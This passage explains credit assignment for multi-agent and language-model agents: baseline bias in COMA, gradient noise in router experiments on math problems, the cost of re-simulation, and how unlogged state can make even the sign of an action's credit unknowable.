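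The protection applies when the baseline is subtracted from the observed return. COMA instead subtracts it from the critic's value for the action taken, so an error in that value can bias the gradient. If the critic values the two actions at 10 and 12 instead of 10 and 8, the average update becomes ¼ (10 − 12) = −0.5, and training favours the worse action.

Experiments with several language models show that the most accurate credit is not necessarily the best training signal. The models answered school mathematics problems, and a router chose which answer to submit. One estimate of each model's contribution was correct on average, but after training its gradient was 15.4 times as noisy as with shared reward. A modified version no longer estimated the contribution correctly, but its gradient was only 0.73 times as noisy as with shared reward over the whole experiment. With three models, neither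 version improved training over shared reward.

With nine models and a router that chose at random, a contribution signal beat shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. Both signals have the same average gradient, so Ben-Gal and Tong attribute the gain to lower noise.

### When re-simulation is impossible or too expensive

Nobody can restore a patient or a damaged robot to an exact earlier state. A simulator of either can be restored, but the credit is then correct only for the simulator.

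Even when restoring is easy, computation limits how much can be checked. In FLARE, evaluating all 20 actions for each of eight agents with 16 sets of random draws takes about 2,500 runs for a single moment, or roughly 250,000 for a 100-step episode. Sixteen sets were still too few to rank the actions. An engineer can check a sample of moments instead, but has to choose between covering more moments and measuring each more precisely.

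For language-model agents, the main obstacle to checking a critic's credit against real outcomes is state that the log doesn't record, such as the contents of a website or database. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that feeding the recorded text back into a model does not restore that state. It may not exactly restore the model's internal state either, so Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to measure how much they differ.

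When a log omits information the agent acted on, even the sign of an action's credit can be unknown. To illustrate Zhang's proof, suppose an agent sees one of two web pages, A or B, equally often. It clicks the left button on A and the right button on B, and always succeeds, but the log doesn't record which page it saw. If the left button works on both pages and the right one only on B, clicking left raises the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with clicking right. If the right button works on both pages and the left one only on A, clicking left lowers it by the same amount. The logs are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to train a critic to identify which button deserves the credit.
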